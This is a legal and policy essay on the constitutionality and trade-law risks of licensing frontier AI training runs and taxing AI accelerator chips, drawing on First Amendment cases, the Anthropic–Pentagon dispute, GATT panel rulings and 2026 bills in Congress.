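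The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. It came closest in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies remove and rank posts. The majority said a company expresses itself when it arranges a feed according to its own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether that would still be true if the company let an AI system determine which posts were hateful, because a human with speech rights might not have made the choice.

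*Moody* also made it harder to strike down a whole law. A challenger must usually show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A judge who thought the First Amendment protected chatbots might therefore leave an access license in force for models that design proteins or control robots.

Lower courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with its chatbot and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the point. In August 2025, however, a federal judge in California struck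 down a state law against deceptive AI-generated election content. That case concerned people who used AI to make political satire, which fits Mark and Scher's distinction.

EFF, a digital rights group that helped bring the encryption challenges, argued that the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models raised the same speech concerns, because people need access to the best tools to express themselves. EFF accepted that real security risks may justify limited rules, but wanted those rules to treat similar models alike.

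The government's interest is strongest in restricting particular answers that a model gives. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests of public models from four American developers. The testers asked ordinary questions without trying to defeat any safeguards, and every model produced information that would probably need an export license in at least one category of military equipment. This supports requiring developers to block those answers more than it supports keeping an entire model from the public, since most of the model's answers would be harmless.

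*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) might support a less drastic rule. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny, even though the law depends on what the sites show. The government could argue that it may likewise require developers to check who users are before giving them access to information about viruses from a model. But the Court relied on the fact that minors have no right to see such material, and it has never recognized a general exception for dangerous technical information.

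**Publishing research.** A law requiring researchers to get approval before publishing their methods would be the hardest to defend. Mark and Scher call this a "classic" prior restraint, meaning a direct ban on publication. They say the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". That wording is from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but the government would struggle under any version of the test.

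In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin did block a magazine article on national security grounds, at the government's request. The article claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. The judge had evidence of what hydrogen bombs can do, and Mark and Scher doubt that a prediction about AI would be enough for a similar order without equally hard evidence.

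They also suggest that courts might protect research less if a company does it, but there is little reason to expect that. The weaker protection for "commercial speech" mainly applies to advertising, and newspapers don't lose their rights by making a profit.

The model license avoids this problem as long as the agency doesn't restrict what developers publish. If the agency approved a training run only on condition that the developer never describe its training method, it would turn a fairly safe license into a restraint on research.

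### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

A developer might have a free-speech claim even if training is not speech, because the government is not allowed to use a lawful power to punish someone for criticizing it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard such a claim can be to decide.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later demanded the right to use the company's models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26.

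The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said military contractors could not do business with it. Hegseth also declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In San Francisco, U.S. District Judge Rita Lin found on March 26 that the measures were probably illegal retaliation and suspended them. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief in the other case. In her final ruling on August 27, Lin held without a trial that the government had in fact retaliated (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, N.D. Cal. 2026). She permanently barred it from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

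Lin relied heavily on the government's own explanation. The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memo that officials wrote after announcing two of the three measures. By the end of the case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust a company that had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract after calling Anthropic a danger to national security.

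Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2-1. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's test, which requires a company to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action.

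The majority accepted the first two points but not the third. The Pentagon had hired Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article about AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the designation, so she did not reach the speech claim.

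The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a contract dispute could explain. Lin also considered the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes as barring them from any business with Anthropic. A disagreement about military uses is a much weaker explanation for stopping a defense contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

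The government was expected to fight Lin's final ruling, according to the Associated Press article *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because in three major cases since 2018 that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

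Neither decision settles whether a model's output is speech, because both concerned statements by Anthropic and its chief executive, but either could matter to the model license. If the agency approved three developers within a month and refused a fourth whose chief executive had just criticized the president, the fourth could easily show that it had spoken and had then been refused. The case would depend on why the agency refused. Fixed criteria and written reasons, recorded before the decision, would help the agency defend a legitimate refusal and would make retaliation easier to detect. Lin also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a fair process before the government acted, so a developer facing refusal should get notice and a chance to answer.

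The model tax gives officials far less opportunity to retaliate, because everyone owes 25 percent and nobody has to approve the purchase. The larger danger is that Congress might design a tax to burden particular speakers.

### Minnesota's tax on ink and paper

The leading case on such taxes is *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1983). Minnesota had a general sales tax but exempted newspapers. In 1971 it added a 4 percent tax on the paper and ink used to produce publications. It did not tax the ingredients of any other product meant for retail sale in this way. In 1974 the state exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink that each publication used in a year, which saved each one up to $4,000 in tax.

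After that, few publishers owed the tax. In 1974 only 11 did, and they produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers. The Star Tribune company paid $608,634 of the $893,355 collected, or about 68 percent. At the 4 percent rate, that implies it used more than $15 million worth of paper and ink.

The Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press and because its exemption made a handful of large papers pay nearly all of it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained that a government can't easily set a crushing rate for a tax that everyone pays, because too many voters would object. That protection disappears when only newspapers pay, and even the threat of a higher rate could make them careful about criticizing officials. Minnesota needed an overriding reason for the special treatment, and raising money was not enough, since the state could have taxed businesses generally.

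O'Connor found no evidence that Minnesota wanted to punish anyone. This set the case apart from *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), in which the Court struck down a 2 percent Louisiana tax on advertising in newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Only 13 of at least 124 publishers had to pay it, and nearly all of their papers opposed Senator Huey Long. A circular that Long and the governor sent to legislators called it "a tax on lying". After *Minneapolis Star*, a newspaper does not have to prove that kind of motive. Minnesota also could not save its tax by arguing that newspapers would have paid more under the ordinary sales tax. The Court did not want judges to decide such cases by comparing tax burdens, because they could easily get the comparison wrong.

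*Leathers v. Medlock* (1991) limited this rule. Arkansas had extended its general sales tax to cable television but exempted newspapers and magazines. Cable companies and a subscriber argued that the state was favoring some media over others. The Court upheld the tax 7–2, again in an opinion by O'Connor. She wrote that a government may tax some speakers and not others unless the tax threatens to suppress particular ideas. That danger arises when a tax singles out the press, targets a small group of speakers, or depends on what they say. The Arkansas tax did none of these things. It covered many other goods and services, and about 100 cable systems had to pay it.

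### Taxing every accelerator or only the largest buyers

Suppose Congress considers two versions of the model tax. One applies to every accelerator. The other exempts the first 100,000 that a company buys each year, so only a few AI developers and cloud companies pay. The table uses a price of $30,000 per chip.

| Accelerators bought in a year | Tax on every chip | Tax with the first 100,000 exempt |
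|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $7.5 million | Nothing |
| 100,000 | $750 million | Nothing |
| 500,000 | $3.75 billion | $3 billion |

The tax on every chip should easily survive a free-speech challenge. Minnesota taxed ink and paper only when someone used them to make a publication, so every taxpayer was a publisher. The chip tax would also apply to an oil company searching for gas, a bank looking for fraud and a laboratory predicting the weather. A federal tax on a single product is also less suspicious, because Congress has no general sales tax and normally taxes particular goods, such as tires and gasoline. Minnesota already had a general sales tax that it could have applied to newspapers.

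A challenger could reply that accelerators are becoming to AI what printing presses are to newspapers. They are often used to produce text and images, and if courts decide that this output is speech, a large share of the tax will fall on producing speech. But *Leathers* allowed a tax that applied to one medium but not its competitors, and the chip tax would apply regardless of who the speakers were or what they said. It would also fall on thousands of buyers, many of whom aren't speakers in any relevant sense.

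The version with the exemption is riskier because it shares the feature O'Connor found most troubling in Minnesota's tax. A few companies would pay the whole tax, and if most of them offered chatbots, they could argue that Congress had targeted a small group of speakers. Sponsors might defend the exemption as help for startups, but Minnesota could have said much the same about small newspapers.

This version would still be easier to defend than the ink tax. The tax depends on how many chips a company buys, so a car manufacturer training self-driving systems would pay on the same terms as a chatbot company. Tax laws often spare small businesses, and the First Amendment becomes relevant only if a court sees the companies that pay as speakers. The government would probably win, but the case would be close enough to encourage a lawsuit. The government's position would be much weaker if Congress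 taxed only chips used for language models, or if the bill's sponsors said they wanted to punish particular companies for their models' politics.

Congress can help small buyers with less risk by making the exemption much smaller. An exemption for only the first 100 chips, worth $750,000 in tax, would benefit universities and startups, but a large and varied group of companies would still pay. A tax credit for small businesses of every kind would be even safer, because it would leave the chip tax uniform.

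A free-speech challenge could also stop a licensing law sooner than a tax. The Star Tribune company sued for a refund of taxes it had paid up to May 1975, and the Supreme Court did not decide the case until March 1983. A chip buyer would normally have to pay first and then sue. A developer challenging a license as a prior restraint may be able to sue without applying for one. Judges treat even a brief loss of free speech as harm that money can't repair, so a judge who thought training was speech would have a strong reason to suspend the licensing requirement at the start of the case.

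## The 1987 Superfund dispute: trade rules on taxing imported chips

A chip tax can satisfy the Constitution and still break a trade agreement. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the United States, have promised not to tax imported goods more heavily than like domestic goods, a rule called national treatment. Because most accelerators come from abroad, foreign governments would examine any American chip tax closely. The most useful precedent is a 1987 dispute over oil and chemicals. A panel of trade experts heard it under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which predates the WTO and is now its main agreement on goods.

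### Two rates for oil

In October 1986 President Reagan signed a law to pay for Superfund, the federal program that cleans up hazardous waste sites. The law raised a tax on oil from 0.79 cents a barrel to 8.2 cents for crude oil received at an American refinery and 11.7 cents for imported petroleum products. Canada, Mexico and the European Economic Community complained.

The United States admitted that it taxed imported petroleum more than domestic petroleum. According to the panel's report, GATT's *United States – Taxes on Petroleum and Certain Imported Substances* (1987), it argued that the difference of 3.5 cents a barrel had no practical effect, since it was about 0.19 percent of the price and would reduce demand by only about 900 barrels a day out of 16.4 million. Canada replied that the difference would bring the U.S. government more than $61 million a year. Mexico pointed out that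 the tax on imports was almost 43 percent higher.

The panel decided it didn't need to settle whose figures were right. Article III:2 of the GATT forbids internal taxes on imports "in excess of those applied, directly or indirectly, to like domestic products". Most of the imported and domestic products were identical, and the rest had substantially the same uses, so they were "like" products. The tax on the imports was higher, which violated the article.

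The panel reasoned that Article III:2 protects fair conditions of competition, not a particular volume of sales, so a government cannot excuse a discriminatory tax by showing that it barely affects trade. A gap of 0.19 percent, or $57 on a $30,000 accelerator, would still break the rule. But the reasoning also supports the model tax, because the panel remarked that a high tax on all producers could hurt foreign ones more than a tiny discriminatory tax, even though only the latter is unlawful.

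### Chemicals inside other products

The same law taxed 42 basic chemicals, whether American or foreign. The tax on benzene was $4.87 a ton. A foreign company could have avoided it by turning its benzene into styrene, a raw material for plastics, before shipping it. So from 1989 Congress also taxed imported styrene and dozens of similar products. The tax on each was roughly what its ingredients would have been taxed if a factory had used them in the United States.

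The Europeans objected that the money would clean up American pollution, so American producers should pay. The panel answered that the GATT treats taxes on products differently from other taxes, such as payroll taxes, but that a tax's purpose doesn't matter. A government can apply a tax on products to imports whether it wants revenue or a cleaner environment. The imported chemicals bore the same tax as domestic ones, so the panel upheld this part of the law. By the same logic, an equal tax on imported and domestic chips would be no weaker under trade law if Congress said openly that it wanted to slow AI.

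The panel criticized one provision, a charge of 5 percent of the whole product's value on importers who failed to document its ingredients. This charge could be far more than the tax on the ingredients. The panel let the provision stand only because the Treasury could write regulations that made the charge unnecessary.

That matters for accelerators because many are imported inside servers. Suppose the chip tax is 25 percent, and an imported server costs $480,000 and contains eight accelerators worth $30,000 each. An American company assembling the same server would bear $60,000 in tax on the chips, so the importer should owe $60,000 too. Taxing the whole server at 25 percent would come to $120,000, and the extra $60,000 would violate Article III:2.

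If an importer can't document the chips' value, the Treasury will need to estimate it without overcharging. The WTO's *National Treatment on Internal Taxation and Regulation*, a guide to past rulings, describes a 1994 case in which the United States charged imported tobacco the average of its charges on two domestic types. Whenever those two charges differed, the average was higher than one of them, and the panel held that even the risk of overcharging was discrimination.

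Foreign governments can also challenge a tax before it takes effect. The panel ruled on the chemical tax in 1987, more than a year before anyone owed it, because companies were already making investment plans around it. An American chip buyer, by contrast, would normally have to pay the model tax before suing.

### An internal tax or a duty

The model tax is much safer as an internal tax than as a duty, because the United States has promised to charge no duty on these chips. WITA's *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector* (2022) recounts how the American and Japanese governments, joined by Canada, first removed their semiconductor tariffs at the request of their own industries. The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 made zero duties a binding commitment for a much larger group of countries and covered computers as well as chips. Even a 1 percent duty on an accelerator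 would break that commitment, so the 25 percent duty that President Trump put on some AI chips in January 2026 needs an exception to be lawful under trade rules.

Under a note to Article III, a tax on both an imported product and the like domestic product is an internal tax, not a customs duty, even if customs officials collect it on arrival. The 1987 panel treated the higher Superfund rate on petroleum products entering the country as an internal tax.

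A later dispute over car parts shows that the government's label doesn't determine a charge's legal category either. China charged 25 percent on imported parts that manufacturers built into cars with too much foreign content, and defended the charge as a customs duty. The WTO's judges ruled that it was an internal charge because whether a company owed it depended on what happened to the parts after they entered China. According to *WTO Cases Brought by the United States against China*, the United States won and China repealed the measures in 2009.

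Congress could reduce the risk by taxing the first sale or use of every accelerator in the United States and collecting the tax from importers at the border. This would also close a gap in the model tax. A company that imported accelerators for its own use would owe $7,500 on each, but one that made identical chips in Arizona and put them straight into its own data center would owe nothing because it never sold them.

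### A chip from Taiwan and a chip from Arizona

Suppose one accelerator is made in Taiwan and an identical one in Arizona, and each costs $30,000 before tax. The table shows three ways to tax them. In the last one, American manufacturers get a credit worth 10 percent of the chip's price.

| Design | Tax on the Taiwanese chip | Tax on the Arizona chip | Likely result under trade rules |
|---|---|---|---|
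| 25 percent on both | $7,500 | $7,500 | Lawful |
| 25 percent on imports only | $7,500 | Nothing | Unlawful without an exception |
| 25 percent on both, with a credit for U.S. manufacture | $7,500 | $4,500 | Unlawful without an exception |

A tax on imported chips alone would break trade rules whatever Congress calls it. As an internal tax, it would tax imported chips more heavily than domestic ones, and as a duty, it would exceed the zero rate that the United States promised.

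The credit is more tempting because it would let Congress slow AI and reward American factories in the same bill. But the United States challenged a very similar tax in 2004, in the first WTO case brought against China. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) set out the complaint in *WTO Dispute Settlement Proceeding Regarding China-Value-Added Tax on Integrated Circuits* (2004). China charged a 17 percent value-added tax on all chips but refunded part of it to companies that made their chips in China. Silicon Semiconductor, a trade publication, reports that importers paid up to five times as much tax as local manufacturers. On a $30,000 chip, an importer could owe $5,100 and a local manufacturer about $1,020.

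China agreed to end the refunds within months, so no panel ruled on them. The case, DS309, is not a precedent, but a country challenging an American credit could repeat the American complaint almost word for word.

USTR also objected to refunds for chips that companies designed in China but had to manufacture abroad, arguing that China was treating some countries' exports better than others'. Congress might like a similar credit for chips that Nvidia or AMD designs in California and has made in Taiwan, since it would please the American companies that lead the industry. But a South Korean designer using the same Taiwanese factory would pay the full tax, and its government could make the same argument USTR made in 2004.

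Congress would face less legal risk if it helped American factories with a separate subsidy rather than a tax break. The GATT lets a government subsidize its own producers with revenue from a tax that applies equally to domestic and imported goods. In 1992 a panel ruled against a lower federal beer tax for certain American brewers. In 1994 the panel in the tobacco case upheld a different charge, which was equal for domestic and imported tobacco, although the money supported only American growers. The panel conceded that a tax refund and a subsidy can have the same economic effect and that the distinction is one of form.

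Congress could therefore collect $7,500 on both accelerators and pay the Arizona factory $3,000 for each chip it makes. The factory would be as well off as under the credit, and the tax would be much easier to defend. Other governments could still object to the payments under the WTO's separate agreement on subsidies if the payments seriously harmed their chipmakers.

The money has to go to producers for making chips rather than to data centers for choosing American ones. On January 30, 2026, a WTO panel ruled against a bonus in the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate and energy law. The bonus added 10 percentage points to a tax credit for energy projects that used American steel and enough American components (Galbraith and Wu 2026, *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*). The United States did not deny that the bonus broke the rules, and argued only that it protected public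 morals by responding to forced labor, theft and unfair competition in China.

The panel rejected that defense after examining how the law worked and why Congress had passed it. Naidu (2026) notes in *Into the Void* that officials had promoted the law as a way to secure energy supplies and expand American manufacturing, not as a moral measure. Projects using Chinese steel could still get the basic credit. A chip credit would have a similar problem if Congress defended it as protection from dangerous AI, because an accelerator made in Arizona can train the same model as one made in Taiwan.

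### When most of the taxed chips are imported

A high share of imports is not enough to prove that an equal tax discriminates, because Article III:2 compares the tax on an imported chip with the tax on a like domestic chip, not the total amounts that foreign and domestic producers bear. Foreign governments could still object that the tax is unequal in practice because it falls mostly on imports. If 95 of every 100 accelerators were imported, imports would bear $712,500 of every $750,000 collected.

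A complaint would be stronger if Congress defined "accelerator" in a way that spared American chips. In 1987 another panel considered Japan's taxes on whisky and brandy, which depended on official quality grades. The tax per liter was about seven times as high for the top grade as for the lowest. The rates did not depend on origin, but almost all European whisky and brandy fell into the higher-taxed grades, while more than half of Japanese whisky and brandy qualified for much lower rates. The panel found discrimination because it could not explain the gaps by objective differences between the drinks.

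A performance threshold could do the same thing to chips. If American factories mostly made accelerators just below the threshold and Taiwanese factories made those just above it, a small technical difference could determine whether the tax on a chip was $7,500 or nothing. Taxing every accelerator avoids this problem. If Congress wants a threshold, it should put a technical reason for the number on the record.

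Taiwan could also compare accelerators with untaxed products. Article III:2 covers goods that are not "like" but compete directly, if a government taxes them differently in a way that protects domestic production. General-purpose processors are an obvious candidate, since Intel makes many of them in the United States and they can run small AI models. The argument is weak for large training runs, where general-purpose processors are not a realistic substitute for accelerators. The United States also imports huge numbers of general-purpose processors, so exempting them would not mainly protect American factories.

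GATT members may also make the less familiar complaint that a lawful but unexpected measure has taken away the benefit of a tariff promise. A chip-exporting country could argue that it negotiated for zero duties in 1996 and then faced a 25 percent tax. Such complaints rarely succeed, and a country that loses one does not have to withdraw the measure, only to agree on an adjustment that satisfies both sides.

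An imported chip may sometimes be taxed more than a domestic one at the same rate. If a $30,000 chip is subject to the 25 percent duty of January 2026, its price after duty is $37,500. A 25 percent excise tax on that price is $9,375, compared with $7,500 on the price before duty. A 1992 panel let Canada calculate sales taxes on imported beer this way. Congress would still do better to tax the price before duty, because the duty may be unlawful.

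An equal tax on all accelerators would probably survive a complaint, then, but exemptions and a narrow definition could change that.

### The security exception

A country that breaks these rules can invoke national security. Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including supplying military forces, wartime, and any "other emergency in international relations".

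The United States has long argued that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies. USTR relied on that reading to defend President Trump's 2018 tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum. Like the chip duty, those tariffs were based on Section 232.

In December 2022, panels hearing complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey ruled against the metal tariffs. They held that a panel can decide whether an international emergency exists. The United States had pointed to a worldwide glut of steel and aluminum, but the panels did not consider this comparable in gravity to war.

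Galbraith and Wu suggest that governments may rely more on the security exception now that the public morals defense has failed, because panels defer more to a country's own judgment about security. Panels do defer on what a country thinks it needs to do in an emergency, but the metal rulings show that a panel may still find there was no emergency, even after the U.S. government has formally found a threat to its security.

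The United States would have a better argument for chips than for steel, since accelerators have important military uses and a Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut off most of the supply. But a tax on imports from Taiwan and South Korea penalizes friendly countries, and most of the chips go to commercial data centers. If Congress wanted to slow AI because AI itself is dangerous, it would also have to explain why that danger was an emergency in international relations and why chips made in Arizona were exempt.

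The government is also trying to change the rule. Naidu describes three papers, submitted between December 2024 and March 2026, in which it asked WTO members to declare that panels cannot review a country's use of the exception. Members could adopt that interpretation by a three-quarters majority. Unlike the equal tax, an import-only chip charge would need the exception, and under that interpretation the United States could defend it simply by invoking security.

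### What breaking the rules would cost

A country that loses before a WTO panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that 132 members proposed filling the vacancies on November 24, the 102nd such proposal, and that the United States refused again.

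A losing government can therefore file an appeal that nobody will decide, which stops the ruling from becoming binding. The United States did this in January 2023 with the metal rulings and in February 2026 with the ruling on its energy credits. In response to the energy ruling, USTR said it would "always take necessary measures to support U.S. jobs". Naidu counts more than 30 rulings appealed this way. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead, but the United States has not.

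Before the WTO's dispute system broke down, violating trade rules could be expensive. The WTO authorized the European Union to retaliate against about $4 billion a year of American goods over a tax break for exporters. The EU began charging extra duties in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October.

The Superfund case also ended in compliance, though it took more than two years. By December 1987 the United States had not acted, and the Europeans were threatening to seek permission to retaliate, according to SUNS (1987), a trade news service. SUNS's *U.S. to Accept Panel Rulings on User Fees and Superfund* (1988) reports that U.S. Trade Representative Clayton Yeutter promised to change the law or offer compensation. Congress set a single rate of 9.7 cents a barrel in December 1989.

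Countries can now retaliate without waiting for a ruling, although the legal basis is disputed. Mondaq's *Measures under Section 232* reports that India calculated that American metal tariffs would collect $1.91 billion on $7.6 billion of its exports, and proposed to collect the same amount from American goods. India treated the tariffs as "safeguards", temporary protection for a struggling industry, because the rules on safeguards allow a faster response. According to Freight News' *WTO members review safeguard actions, exchange views on measures affecting steel products*, the United States answered that the tariffs were security measures and that India therefore had no right to retaliate.

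If Taiwan used India's method against an import-only chip tax, it could claim $75 million in duties on American goods for every 10,000 accelerators it sold to the United States. The duties might fall on farmers or aircraft makers with no connection to AI. A trade panel could not repeal the tax, but complaints from these producers could persuade Congress to do so.

An American court wouldn't strike down the tax over a trade violation either. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it provided that they have no effect where they conflict with a federal statute. The same law bars anyone except the U.S. government from suing under the agreements or using them to challenge a federal action. A chip importer seeking a refund could challenge the model tax under the Constitution, but not under Article III:2.

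Judges have applied that law strictly. In *Corus Staal v. Department of Commerce* (2005), a Dutch steel company argued that American officials had calculated a duty by a method that WTO rulings had condemned. The federal appeals court upheld the method and left Congress and the executive branch to decide whether to comply with the rulings. Courts sometimes read an ambiguous statute so that it doesn't violate a treaty, so a trade rule might influence a dispute over an unclear exemption, but it would not override a clear 25 percent rate.

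Foreign governments seem to have reached a similar view of how much a WTO case is worth. By early December, no WTO complaint about the January 2026 chip duty had been publicly reported. The duty's many exemptions may be one reason, and another is that exporting countries were negotiating with Washington over wider tariffs. Brazil asked for a panel in November over separate American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on its products. The United States blocked the request, but it cannot do so again if Brazil makes a second one.

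The United States has a separate tariff on Chinese semiconductors, which starts at zero and is due to rise by June 2027. China Daily's *China firmly opposes US additional tariff on semiconductors from China* reports that the Chinese government said the tariff violates WTO rules but raised the matter in direct talks with the United States.

### Why a training license raises fewer objections

The model license neither taxes chips nor stops them at the border. Article III also covers rules on how people use imported products, and a training run needs accelerators, but the license applies in the same way wherever the chips came from. That makes it very different from a chip export license. China complained to the WTO about American chip export controls in December 2022, and Taiwan joined the talks because of its own large interest in the trade, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

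The agency could still create a trade problem through the conditions it attached to its approvals. In the 1980s Canada reviewed foreign takeovers of its companies, and some investors promised to buy Canadian goods to win approval. A GATT panel ruled in 1984 that those promises discriminated against imports. An AI agency would discriminate in the same way if it approved a training run on the condition that the developer use chips made in Arizona.

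The 1984 panel also said that national treatment under the GATT protects imported products, not foreign companies. A claim that the agency refused a foreign-owned developer because of its nationality would have to rest on the agreement on trade in services, which the United States also cited in its 2004 complaint against China. The agency would avoid that claim by approving developers on the same terms regardless of nationality.

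## The 2026 proposals in Congress: what a new statute would change

Much of the legal trouble with licensing and taxing AI comes from stretching old statutes, and a new act of Congress would avoid it. In early December 2026 there were three serious proposals on frontier AI: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

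As described, none of the bills taxes chips or requires permission to begin a training run. The model tax and the model license are therefore both quite different from what Congress is considering.

The bills also came late in this Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. Beyer released the SAFE AI draft on December 2 and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

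### When the government steps in

The table adds an older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

| Bill | What triggers it | Who tests the model | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Release of an advanced model | Independent organizations | Refusal of approval |
| FRONTIER | In the July 2026 text, training above 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | Independent organizations | A government order against a dangerous model |
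| SAFE AI | Use inside the company, or release | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary's decision to block it |
| Risk Evaluation Act | A compute threshold | Energy Department program | Ban on deployment outside the program |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a license. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. When officials asked OpenAI to hold back its models in June 2026, the company had no formal order to challenge. Under this bill, a developer would receive a decision that it could challenge in court. But the bill requires approval at release, and a free-speech claim is stronger for release than for training.

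The SAFE AI draft would go further. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Computation is an obvious input. If CAISI limited a company's largest training run to doubling each year instead of quadrupling, the run would grow eightfold in three years instead of 64-fold. The model license doesn't include this power, though its agency could try to get the same result by attaching conditions to approvals.

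Most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they would be eight times as big after those 18 months.

Companies required to admit evaluators could claim that the government has taken their property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court treated safety inspections required as a condition of a permit differently. Congress could use that distinction by making evaluators' access a condition of approval to deploy a model, rather than a duty for every AI company.

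### The 10^26 threshold in the FRONTIER Act

Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with Trahan as a cosponsor. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes, which settles most of the dispute over which stages to count.

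The heaviest duties would apply only to developers that pass the threshold and also meet revenue and spending tests. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, for which the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, would face assessments by licensed inspectors.

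Because a developer must meet both tests, a laboratory that spent $4 billion but had no product to sell would not count as large. It could train a model with 10^27 operations and would not need the risk plan or the audit. The model license would cover that run regardless of the laboratory's revenue.

The bill repeats the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" in many of its definitions, which should protect it from the objection that Judge Hendrix raised to the silencer registry. But copying the wording into the model license would cause trouble, because the July text covers only a model "made available or used" in such commerce, and a developer applying to start a training run has no model yet. A licensing statute should instead refer to developers that operate across state lines, or to chips that have crossed a border.

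The bill also has a drafting error in its most important part. It lets an official raise the threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 and has no subsection (l). The intended meaning is clear, because l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and definition 12 contains the 10^26 figure. A judge would probably correct the mistake, but Congress should fix it so that a developer's lawyers cannot argue about it.

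Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Keeping state laws would make the whole system harder to strike down in court. If a federal act replaced state rules and a judge then struck down its licensing provisions but not its ban on state regulation, neither federal licensing nor state rules would remain. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

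### Penalties and the route to court

In the announcement, Jacobs promises civil penalties for violations but gives no amounts. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a penalty of $1 million per violation in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue, so companies could choose to pay the fine rather than comply. The 2025 Senate bill is harsher, with penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. A developer that broke that law for 90 days would owe at least $90 million, more than the $75 million model tax on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators.

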